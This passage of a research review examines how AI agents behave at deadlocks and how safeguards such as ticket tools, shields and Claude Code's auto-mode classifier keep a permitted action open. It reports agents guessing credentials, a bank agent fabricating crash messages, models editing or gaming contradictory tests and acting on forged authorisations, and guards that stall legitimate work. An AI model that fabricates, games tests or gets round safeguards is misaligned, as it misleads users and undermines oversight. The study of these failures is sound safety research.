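| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% |
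| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% |

The comparison between models only partly supports Chen and colleagues' argument that excessive persistence drives unsafe workarounds. Haiku used up its steps in nine runs out of ten and almost never made an unsafe request. Sol always stopped by itself, yet made one in 4.1% of runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for 98 of the 166 runs with an unsafe request. A model's tendency to make unsafe requests therefore seems partly separate from its tendency to keep going.

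### The effect of adding an exit

Each run with the ticket tool is paired with a run without it that has the same model, task and obstacle. Among the 4,271 pairs in which both runs met a persistent barrier and reached the evidence point, the tool reduced the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, or from 166 runs to 29.

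The agents were also told to use the tool for problems they couldn't fix, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the instruction's. They could already end the task truthfully without the tool, so much of the benefit may have come from telling them explicitly that handing over was acceptable. A company that wants its agents to use an exit should probably do more than provide one.

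Agents with the tool may also have misbehaved less because they had less time to do so. Their calls after the evidence point fell from 38.9 to 17.5 on average. If unsafe runs had fallen in the same proportion, about 75 would have remained, but only 29 did. The shorter runs could still explain more of the drop if unsafe requests tend to come late. In one recorded run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence at step 13 but didn't start guessing credentials until step 69.

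Most of the obstacles were environment faults rather than safeguards. The write-protected source code came closest to a real safeguard. Without the ticket tool, agents ended these runs appropriately only 17.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the other five persistent barriers. With the tool, the figure rose to 72.9%, the largest gain for any of the twelve obstacles. The results therefore don't suggest that an exit is less useful when the obstacle resembles a safeguard, although a single such obstacle is weak evidence.

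### Unused exits and premature handovers

The ticket tool had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen model, which usually stopped by declaring its work unverified. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave this model a monitor that detects patterns of failure in the tool output, then reminds the model to review what work is still possible and offers a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, the model asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs with the monitor, compared with 16.3% without it. The monitor had no clear effect on tasks without an obstacle.

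This time, when the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent resumed work. This raised the share of blocked tasks it eventually completed from 7.6% to 21.8%. When the source code was write-protected, completed repairs rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. A way to ask for help can therefore let an agent finish more tasks as well as stop it from misbehaving, provided that someone acts on the request. The script did so immediately and correctly, but most companies can't expect that of their staff.

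A person would also need a useful ticket. In the main experiment, about 74% of the 3,149 rated tickets contained enough information for someone to act on. Nearly all the others didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the tickets and rated its own highest, although it wasn't shown which model had written each one.

An exit can also end work that the agent could have finished. In one condition, the test environment failed twice and then recovered. Ten of 816 runs with the ticket tool ended in a request for help, nine of them from Terra, and none of the ten produced a repair. This loss is small compared with the benefit when barriers persist, but it would grow in a workplace where most obstacles are temporary.

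### False explanations when truthful ones run out

The agents in ImpasseBench could always stop truthfully. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), at the bank J.P. Morgan, instead removed the truthful responses available to an agent one by one.

Rodríguez and colleagues began their study after an accidental finding. A tester asked a banking agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for billing information without completing an identity check, and the agent refused several times. When the tester threatened that the agent's connection would "die", it produced three fake error messages that looked like a software crash. Once the tester offered to complete the identity check, the agent carried on as normal. The researchers use the term *constraint-evasive fabrication* for cases like this, where an agent that cannot satisfy all its rules at once invents an external obstacle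 and presents it as fact.

In the controlled version, the agent played a bank employee who had to help with billing but whose software would not let it open the billing records. A second AI model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The instructions became more restrictive from level to level:

| Level | Main change | Turns with fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Threat of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, hints at fabrication | 0 of 360 |
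| 4 | The agent may no longer reveal data | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | No billing data, and no stepping out of the role | 8 of 60 |
| 6 | No citing bank policy as a reason | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | No retracting earlier statements, and examples of false explanations supplied | 29 of 60 |

At the first four levels, some prompts already hinted at fabrication, but the agent didn't fabricate anything while it had other ways to respond, so hints alone were not enough to make it fabricate.

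However, the agent sometimes broke its rules at those levels. It revealed data from its instructions in 62 instances and stepped out of its role in 26. Some of what Rodríguez and colleagues call honest exits were breaches of other restrictions, so closing those exits partly replaced one kind of failure with another.

The agent also began to fabricate at level 5, even though it could still truthfully cite policy or withdraw what it had said. In a trial across five bank departments, Rodríguez and colleagues report that only the compliance officer didn't fabricate at this level, and they suggest that its formal role let it say that it wasn't authorised to comment. However, their appendix quotes an excuse that the compliance officer invented at level 5, which weakens the trial as evidence that giving agents a permitted way to decline helps prevent fabrication.

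The figure of 29 turns in 60 (48%) needs similar caution. In four longer sessions at level 7, the agent fabricated in 71 of 240 turns (30%), and in one of those sessions it never fabricated. By level 7, the prompt also contained examples of false explanations and fragments of error messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of closing the last exit from the effect of suggesting what to say. All the sessions used GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer models may behave differently.

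Fabrication does not bypass the block, since the billing records stayed closed, but it hides the legitimate way past it. If an agent reports a missing authorisation as a timeout, the customer waits for a repair when someone should be granting the authorisation.

Giving an agent the correct information after it has started fabricating may not make it stop. When the researchers gave the agent the correct balance before any fabrication, it reported that balance. When they gave it the balance after three turns of fabrication, it ignored the figure and continued with its story. They ran each condition only once, so the result is a reason to provide a way out early, but it doesn't prove that a late one fails.

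### Tests that no honest repair can pass

An impossible requirement can also deadlock a task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. The agent had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. It could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions, which makes cheating easy to count.

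The harder tasks came from real software projects, with 349 tasks in each of two versions. In one version, the researchers changed one expected result, and OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, and GPT-5 cheated in 54%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that produced whatever answer each test expected. Making the tests read-only prevented the editing but not the other method, so it helped most with models that relied on editing.

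Zhong and colleagues also told agents to submit a short message if they found an error in the task. The message ended the run and flagged it for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The instructions in the original runs already told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed. But the program kept returning failed submissions and required agents to complete a fixed number of turns. The new option gave agents a way to follow the original instruction. A written instruction to stop may have little effect if the software keeps prompting the agent for another attempt.

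The prompt's wording can have a large effect even without such an option. On an easier set of 103 tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when the prompt asked it to implement the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. The rate was 1% under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. o3 still cheated in 33% of cases under that prompt.

Zhang's experiment tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven of the harder tasks. Agents could always ask a human for help, refuse or stop. In some runs, a message falsely claimed that someone in charge had authorised changes to the protected tests.

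| Information given to the agent | Runs | Runs with an edit to the protected tests |
|---|---|---|
| No false authorisation | 150 | 0 |
| False authorisation | 52 | 3 |

Sol made two of the three edits, both when it had a full set of editing tools. Gemini made the third and reversed it on the next turn. An exit may therefore not protect against an agent that mistakes a forged permission for a real one.

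Every run had the exits, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they explain the 150 runs without an edit. The models were also newer than those in ImpossibleBench, and Zhang told them at the start that the tests were contradictory. Each combination of model and condition had only two to seven runs. The experiment shows that instructions influence which exit an agent takes. Fable asked for human help in every run under Zhang's own strict instructions, but under a prompt that told agents to stop at a flawed test, it asked in none of the seven runs without other information.

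### Permitted routes that agents don't find

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under security restrictions that companies actually use, whereas ImpasseBench used mostly faults and ImpossibleBench relied mostly on a written rule. Twelve agents attempted 89 tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. The strictest level limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator privileges. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered them only when a command failed.

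The researchers checked which tasks had a permitted solution under the strictest policy. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked. For another 32, they wrote new, compliant solutions. The remaining seven tasks required something the policy prohibited, so they were true task deadlocks.

Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all twelve agents, and average costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost, perhaps because it spent more effort looking for other ways to complete the tasks.

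The deadlocked tasks can't fully explain the larger losses. They make up seven of the 89 tasks, so they could lower an agent's success rate by at most 7.9 points. Scoring errors on two other tasks could account for up to another 2.2. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points, so at least eight points came from tasks with a permitted solution. With only three attempts per task, chance could have contributed, but the pattern suggests that agents often fail to find the permitted route. A shield that offers a permitted next step could help.

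The additional failures under the restrictions were mostly runs that timed out or produced a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early. This resembles the persistence in ImpasseBench, but the main results concern success and cost, so they don't show how often an agent tried to evade the policy. The operating system enforced the restrictions, including on programs that the agent started.

### Exits and the frequency of blocks

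ImpasseBench and ImpossibleBench both compare agents with and without an exit, so they are direct evidence that an exit, together with an instruction to use it, reduces workarounds in many models. None of the five experiments varied how often the agent's legitimate actions were blocked while keeping everything else the same. For agents, there is therefore much less evidence that *frequent* blocks create the pressure than that exits relieve it.

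Zhong and colleagues found that the average cheating rate on the contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38% when agents could submit several times and received feedback after each failure. Repeated failure may have made cheating more likely, but an agent with more submissions also has more chances to cheat and more information about how to pass.

Rodríguez and colleagues counted how often the software rejected the agent's actions. At level 4, it rejected 31 actions in 60 turns, and the agent fabricated nothing. The first trial at level 5 had only 16 rejections, but the agent fabricated in eight turns. Two of the longer sessions had 46 rejections each, and the agent fabricated in one turn at level 5 and in 30 turns at level 7. In these sessions, the instructions and the responses still open to the agent seem to have mattered more than the number of rejections, although the study wasn't designed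 to compare them.

A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks and exits, but block 1 in 100 harmless actions in some runs and 1 in 10 in others. It would need to count workarounds per block as well as per run. Otherwise, an agent that reacted the same way to every block would appear to get worse under pressure only because it met more blocks.

The frequency of blocks would matter to a company even if it didn't affect how an agent behaves after each one. At the average rates in ImpasseBench, about 39 of 1,000 runs that need outside help would include an unsafe request if agents had no ticket tool, compared with about seven if they had one. Halving the number of runs that need outside help would reduce the 39 to about 20, so in this example adding the ticket tool prevents more unsafe requests than removing half of the obstacles.

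## How can a mechanism be built so that a permitted action always remains?

A ticket tool gives an agent a way out after it gets stuck, much as a set-up mode does for someone at a lathe. If engineers can describe every state a system may enter, they can also calculate in advance where an agent would get stuck and build the safeguard so that the agent never reaches those states.

### A game against the environment

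In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) take this approach with agents that learn by trial and error. Their *shield* checks each action and blocks those that would break a safety rule. To build it, they treat safety as a game. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as a change in the wind, and then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* W is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does.

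Engineers can find W by elimination:

1. Start with every safe state.
2. Remove each state in which some move by the environment would leave the agent without an action that leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

Let δ(g, l, a) be the state that follows when the system is in state g, the environment makes move l and the agent takes action a. The shield then permits the actions in the set

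{ a : δ(g, l, a) in W }.

For every state in W, this set contains at least one action, because step 2 would otherwise have removed the state. Every permitted action leads back into W, so an agent that starts there never leaves. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield "cannot deadlock". They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, under the engineers' model of the environment, the agent could not guarantee avoiding a violation after taking it.

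An invented delivery drone with four states shows why the elimination matters.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Wait | Base |
| Base | Fly out | Field |
| Field | Return | Base |
| Field | Fly further | Far |
| Far | Return | Base in still air, Crashed in a headwind |
| Far | Hover | Crashed, because the battery runs out |
| Crashed | None | None |

A naive rule might forbid only actions that would cause a crash in the next step. It lets the drone fly from Field to Far because that move doesn't cause a crash. If the drone then meets a headwind, the rule forbids both returning and hovering, leaving no permitted action. This is a strict deadlock, and the drone still crashes because blocking its actions doesn't keep it in the air.

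The elimination starts with Base, Field and Far. The first pass removes Far, because a headwind leaves no safe action there. The second pass removes nothing, since the drone can wait at Base and return from Field. The shield therefore blocks only one action, flying from Field to Far, and the drone always has a permitted move.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A rule that checked only the next second would allow opening it at 94 litres. Two seconds later the tank could hold 98 litres, and the agent would have to either risk an overflow or close the valve before the three seconds were up.

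On a calm day the drone could have flown to Far and back, so the shield's block at Field would be a false block. Adding an exit can remove such blocks. If the company builds a landing pad at Far, the drone can land there in a headwind, so Far stays in the winning region and the shield permits the flight.

### Permitted actions that lead somewhere

This kind of shield prevents strict deadlock but not task deadlock. If the customer lives at Far, the drone without a landing pad can wait at Base forever without delivering anything.

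Nonblocking supervisors, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in control theory in the 1980s, deal with this. The calculation also removes every state from which the system can no longer reach a marked state, meaning one in which its task is complete. If the only marked state is Far, the calculation removes Far as unsafe, then Base and Field because neither leads to a completed delivery. No supervisor exists, so the engineers learn before the first flight that they need a landing pad or a bigger battery.

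Both methods depend on the model of the environment. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any behaviour that the model excludes counts as a win for the agent, so the shield then permits every action. If a fault let three litres a second into the tank, the shield could still avoid deadlock but give no protection.

An agent can also come to depend on its shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Agents with a shield performed better during training, but in most experiments their final strategies produced more unsafe behaviour than those of agents trained without one. The researchers suggest that the shield has to stay on after training. Removing it may leave an agent that is more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

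### When every action carries some risk

In the game, a tiny chance of a crash counts as much as a certain one. Many real systems would have no winning region under this rule, because some risk remains whatever the agent does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses probabilities.

For each action a, they compute val(a), the lowest probability of an accident that the agent can still achieve after taking a. An absolute limit λ would permit a only if its risk is at most λ. Jansen and colleagues warn that such a limit may leave some states with no permitted action. Their own shield compares each action with the safest one available. If optval is the lowest val(a) in the current state and δ is now a number between 0 and 1, the shield permits a when

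δ × val(a) ≤ optval.

With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield permits everything. Suppose an agent has three actions:

| Accident risk | Absolute limit of 0.10 | Relative threshold, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Blocked | 0.270 ≤ 0.30, permitted |
| 0.32 | Blocked | 0.288 ≤ 0.30, permitted |
| 0.60 | Blocked | 0.540 > 0.30, blocked |

According to a lemma in the paper, the system with the shield is deadlock-free if and only if the system without it is. This holds because the shield never blocks the safest action. That action has val(a) = optval, and multiplying that value by a number no greater than 1 cannot push it over the threshold.

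The drawback is that the shield now permits an action with a 30% risk of an accident. That may be right for a car already sliding on ice, which can't just stop, but it would be a strange rule for an agent that could stop and ask someone.

Adding "stop" to the list of actions creates the opposite problem. If stopping has no risk, optval is 0, and for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action with a risk above zero, even one in a million. The relative threshold is then far stricter than the absolute limit, and the agent may be in a task deadlock. A designer could combine the two thresholds by permitting every action with a risk below λ and, if there are none, only the safest action. This rule is also deadlock-free. It would permit the one-in-a-million action here and only the 30% action in the earlier case.

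The risk values assume that the agent chooses well afterwards, so a series of poor choices can make an accident likely even though the shield permitted each one. Jansen and colleagues also looked only ten steps ahead in their experiments, to keep the computation manageable. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it won 1% without the shield and only 7% with it. Ten steps were too few to stop the ghosts from encircling the agent, and an encircled agent still has a permitted action even though every action is probably fatal.

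Jansen and colleagues also have the shield lower δ when the agent stops making progress, which permits riskier actions, and restore it once progress resumes. This addresses task deadlock directly, but it also lets an agent obtain looser rules by stalling.

Könighofer and colleagues compute the risks while the agent is running, which lets them handle environments too large to analyse beforehand. The agent may reach its next decision before the calculation is finished, so they recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. Even a shield proven free of deadlocks can therefore need a fallback action in case the calculation is late.

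### Pairing each block with a next step

These shields choose among a short list of actions. But a language-model agent writes its tool calls as text, with endless possible arguments, and often has to follow a manual written for human staff. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is a shield designed for such agents. Whenever it blocks a call, it suggests one that complies with the manual.

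In the researchers' main example, an agent must book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The user asks for business class but gives no urgent reason.

Language models first translate the manual into three kinds of formal rules. Temporal rules set the order of calls, such as requiring a distance check for a route before any booking for it. Obligations require something to happen, such as a confirmed booking before the session ends. The remaining rules limit a call's arguments, such as the travel class. Software turns the temporal rules and obligations into a game like the drone's and marks the calls at each point. A call is *unsafe* if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and *progressing*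 if it brings an outstanding obligation closer to being met.

Before the distance check, every booking counts as unsafe and the check counts as progressing. An agent that tries to book anyway receives the rule it broke and the exact call that runs the check. Once the check returns 700 km, booking a flight counts as progressing. If the agent then asks for business class, a solver finds arguments that satisfy the rules, and the agent receives a suggestion to make the same booking in economy. The agent can still make any other safe call.

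MENTOR treats a call as safe only if a compliant way to complete the task still exists afterwards, so it resembles a nonblocking supervisor more than a plain shield. It even treats ending the session as unsafe while the booking is outstanding, which removes the one action that almost every other mechanism permits. If every flight were full, the agent could neither book nor stop unless the formal rules included an alternative, such as reporting that no seat exists. Anand and colleagues say the rules must state such alternatives explicitly. In their main benchmark, MENTOR lets the agent end the session after 25 calls, whatever is still outstanding. The bank agent that invented computer faults when its instructions ruled out truthful answers suggests why having a permitted alternative is important.

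### Results against guards that only block

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three guards that block calls without proposing a compliant alternative. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call, Progent has a model write rules about a call's arguments, and AgentSpec applies fixed rules. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded on 44 airline tasks, with five runs per task. The MENTOR column is for the version that gives advice as text.

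| Agent's model | No guard | DynaGuard | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24% | 35% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3 | 46% | 37% | 45% | 51% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6 | 63% | 39% | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 46% | 33% | 49% | 51% | 59% |

The researchers also tested these four models in three other domains. MENTOR beat all three guards in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and domain. AgentSpec did better in the other two, both with Qwen3.6, but its leads of five and two points could easily be chance. Commercial models gained less consistently. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 47% to 65%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 67%.

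In some of the failures, agents stalled after a block. On one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of those the agent never booked any flight. In another case, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple searches, because it wrongly required the agent to ask the user for confirmation first. The agent repeated the same three calls until it reached the limit.

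Explaining a refusal can show an agent how to get around it. The booking tool's own message gave an urgent need as the requirement for business class, and unguarded agents often invented one. MENTOR suggests an economy seat, which gives the agent something useful to do without telling it what to fake.

The comparison still doesn't show how much of the gain comes from MENTOR's suggestions. Progent's rules didn't account for earlier calls and DynaGuard often misinterpreted the manual, so both also blocked the wrong things. Running MENTOR without its suggestions would better isolate their effect.

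MENTOR's guarantees also apply to the formal rules, which may differ from the manual. One model translates the manual, another writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements until the rules and test cases match. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a match is evidence, but not proof, of a correct translation. The choice of translating model can matter a great deal. In one domain, a Qwen3 agent's probability of succeeding three times in a row was 64% with rules by Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules by Claude Sonnet. In another domain, Sonnet's rules did slightly better.

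A further model, the labeler, turns requests and tool outputs into facts that the rules can use. A mechanism that always offers a next step is of little use if the labeler misidentifies the step the agent has reached. In one domain, the same probability was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeler and at most 7% with any of five open-weight models not specially trained for the job. The agent did far better than 7% with no shield.

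### Claude Code's auto mode

Coding agents seldom have a manual precise enough to formalise. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic instead uses a language model to judge the agent's actions. This classifier far outperformed the professional testers who reviewed approval prompts.

The agent can read files and edit files within the project without a check. A two-stage classifier checks most other actions. The first stage is a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, that gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on tool calls by its employees, on real "overeager" actions, where an agent had exceeded what the user authorised, and on simulated data theft.

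| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage reduces false blocks from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the system miss more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The security organisation Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic reports that improvements cut the miss rate on these from 12% to 7%.

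When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than try to bypass the block. Anthropic says this makes false blocks "survivable", since the agent usually has to retry only once after each one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

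Isolated mistakes will rarely trigger the handover. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 false blocks. The limits are more likely to apply when the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the classifier keeps misjudging the same legitimate job. A person can tell these cases apart and let the legitimate job continue. An unattended run ends instead, which is the weakest exit, and workers are least able to notice false blocks in these runs.

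Users can also get a blocked action allowed by authorising it explicitly. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get past a block. Asking the agent to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise it to delete the shared copies, but specifically asking for that deletion may. Relying on user authorisation is also a weak point, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

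Some blocks, which Anthropic calls *hard denies*, cannot be overridden within auto mode. They cover actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside party, and organisations can add their own. A user who needs such an action has to run the command by hand or switch to another mode. Running the command by hand bypasses the safeguard for that command only, whereas switching modes removes it from everything the agent does until the user switches back. If hard denies become frequent, switching modes will look more convenient.

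Auto mode also suspends some earlier bypasses by ignoring the broadest approval rules, such as those that allow any Python program. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again in other modes.

It is harder to tell how often auto mode interrupts people needlessly. The software company Gusto adopted it because approval prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^26). False blocks alone could therefore account for Gusto's figure, and we can't rule that out without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

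### Does a theorem make false blocks unavoidable?

A gatekeeper that has to approve each program a coding agent writes faces a mathematical limit. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no finite set of rules can certify all safe programs and no unsafe ones if a machine must be able to check every certificate.

The proof uses a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For example, the program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe. A rulebook that certified every safe program of this kind could identify every computation that never stops. Alan Turing's work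 on the halting problem rules that out.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program therefore can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure.

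The result depends on several assumptions, and relaxing any of them changes what a gatekeeper can do:

| Assumption | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|
| Programs can express any computation and run for any length of time | With a time limit, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. A checker that is always right needs about that long for some programs. |
| The gatekeeper decides before the program runs | A monitor can let the program start and block only the forbidden action itself. |
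| The gatekeeper has to approve every safe program | It can approve a smaller, checkable class that contains all the programs people need. |

Under these assumptions, a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must refuse infinitely many safe ones or leave them waiting. But nobody needs most of those programs, and a false block is a block of legitimate work. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can approve everything it is obliged to approve, and nothing unsafe, whenever some checkable class includes all the required programs and no unsafe ones. False blocks can therefore be avoided when the legitimate work fits into such a class.

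His simulations suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause the problem. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one whose status he could determine. But random programs are a poor model of what coding agents write, and an agent trying to deceive the gatekeeper could delay the forbidden action as long as necessary.

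In his experiments, crude rules cause far more false refusals than the theorem does. He tested the simplest safe rule on small systems that a computer can classify perfectly. This rule refuses any system that contains the forbidden action anywhere. It approved 72% of the safe systems with three states but only 47% of those with five, although a more precise rule could have approved every safe system.

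The theorem matters little for the drone or the water tank, because their models have finitely many states. It matters more for auto mode, which has to judge scripts that could compute anything. By Pérez-Acle's argument, any fast classifier must get some programs wrong or decline to judge them. But refusing a program doesn't have to create a task deadlock, because the agent can often rewrite it in a form that is easier to check. For example, a gatekeeper can easily check a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture if it stops at a million, though nobody can certify one with no upper limit.

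## Is an always available action necessary or sufficient for a safeguard to survive?

A usable permitted action appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a safeguard to last. Lift doors and the code locks on nuclear weapons are evidence that a safeguard can last without one, and emergency access to patient records is evidence that a safeguard with one may not last.

### Lift doors

The interlock on a lift keeps the car from moving while a door is open, and passengers can't override it. If a door jams, the lift is useless to them until a mechanic arrives. But no passenger needs the car to move with its doors open, so false blocks come only from faults. When one happens, people can usually take the stairs or another lift, and they can't reach the switches or wiring.

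Lift accidents are rare. Occupational Health & Safety's *Manhattan Elevator Fatality Triggers Suspension* (2012) cites an average of six deaths a year among passengers using lifts at work in the United States from 1992 to 2003. That figure covers every kind of lift accident, so it is only indirect evidence that few interlocks are disabled or broken.

Mechanics, by contrast, may have to move a car with its doors open to reach its roof, which they do with a "jumper" wire that bypasses the safety circuit. The New York City Department of Investigation and Department of Buildings' *DOI and DOB Issue Findings in Investigation of Fatal Elevator Incident* (2012) describes this as commonplace, and says industry standards and city rules accept it if the mechanic removes the wire before the lift returns to service. In December 2011 a lift in a Manhattan office building rose with its doors open and killed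 a woman who was stepping in. The investigators concluded that a jumper had apparently been left in place. The maintenance company had also put the lift back into service without calling city inspectors. The city suspended the owner's licence and issued the company 23 violations, with a minimum penalty of $117,000.

Inspectors then checked 658 other lifts, concentrating on those with recent work or outstanding tests, and found no similar condition. If the sample had been random, finding none in 658 would suggest a true rate below about 0.5%. Mechanics had good reason to remove stray jumpers after such a publicised death, so the normal rate may be higher, but it is probably far below 27%, the share of machines that German safety professionals estimated had defeated safeguards.

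OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a similar death at a hospital in Houston, where incorrect wiring had bypassed the door interlock. That bypass seems to have been a mistake rather than a response to an incentive.

The lift interlock has lasted even though passengers can't override it, so not everyone a safeguard restricts needs a way round it. But mechanics do have an authorised way round the interlock, so the example leaves open whether people need one when their work regularly conflicts with a safeguard.

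### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* keeps a US nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The locks date from the early 1960s, when American weapons were kept at allied airfields with little to prevent an ally from taking one. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to install the locks.

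The armed forces resisted the locks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They eventually accepted the locks, partly because locks made it acceptable to spread the weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them.

Early versions were relatively easy to wire around. Designers responded by burying the lock deep inside the weapon, and later models disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tampers with the lock, after which it has to go back to the factory. There seems to be no public account of anyone arming a weapon by defeating its lock, though any government would have reason to keep such a case secret. The best-known alleged failure was internal. According to a widely repeated but disputed account, the unlock code at US missile silos was set to eight zeros for years, in which case the lock would have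 stayed in place but given almost no protection.

These locks rarely block legitimate work in peacetime, because no one's work requires detonating a weapon. Crews do need to practise, and some models accept a training code that produces a useful response without unlocking the weapon. In a war, a lock that blocked legitimate use could have very serious consequences. According to an article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks, no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons.

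The navy's choice fits the argument about exits better than the locks do. A submarine at sea may have trouble receiving messages, so a crew with a legitimate order might never get the code. For decades the navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew.

### Exits that are slow or go unanswered

Modern diesel engines spray a urea solution called diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust to reduce pollution. If the fluid runs out, or a sensor reports that its quality is poor, the software limits the engine's power or speed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) explains that a faulty sensor can trigger these limits even when there is enough fluid and no emissions problem. A sensor error in 2021 caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall.

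Farmers with a false block could still take the machine to a certified repair shop. Land Line's *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers* (2026) describes this as the requirement until the EPA allowed repairs on the farm in early February 2026. During a harvest, the trip may cost more than the repair.

A simple formula shows when an exit is too poor to help. If a block costs k without an exit, trying the exit takes time t, and the exit works with probability a, the expected cost of a block is

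k′ = t + (1 − a)k.

For the technician in the earlier example, k is 12 minutes. An approval that takes two minutes and always comes reduces the delay to two minutes. If it takes six minutes and comes only half the time, the average delay is 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12 minutes, so asking for approval saves no time. Similarly, in the Philadelphia hard-stop trial, some patients waited days for a drug even though their doctors had ways to get past the block.

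### Exits that become the normal route

An override that is easy to use has the opposite weakness. Hospitals restrict which patient records each employee can open, but nobody can predict who will need which record. Many systems therefore offer "break the glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, usually the clinician has to give a reason, the software logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

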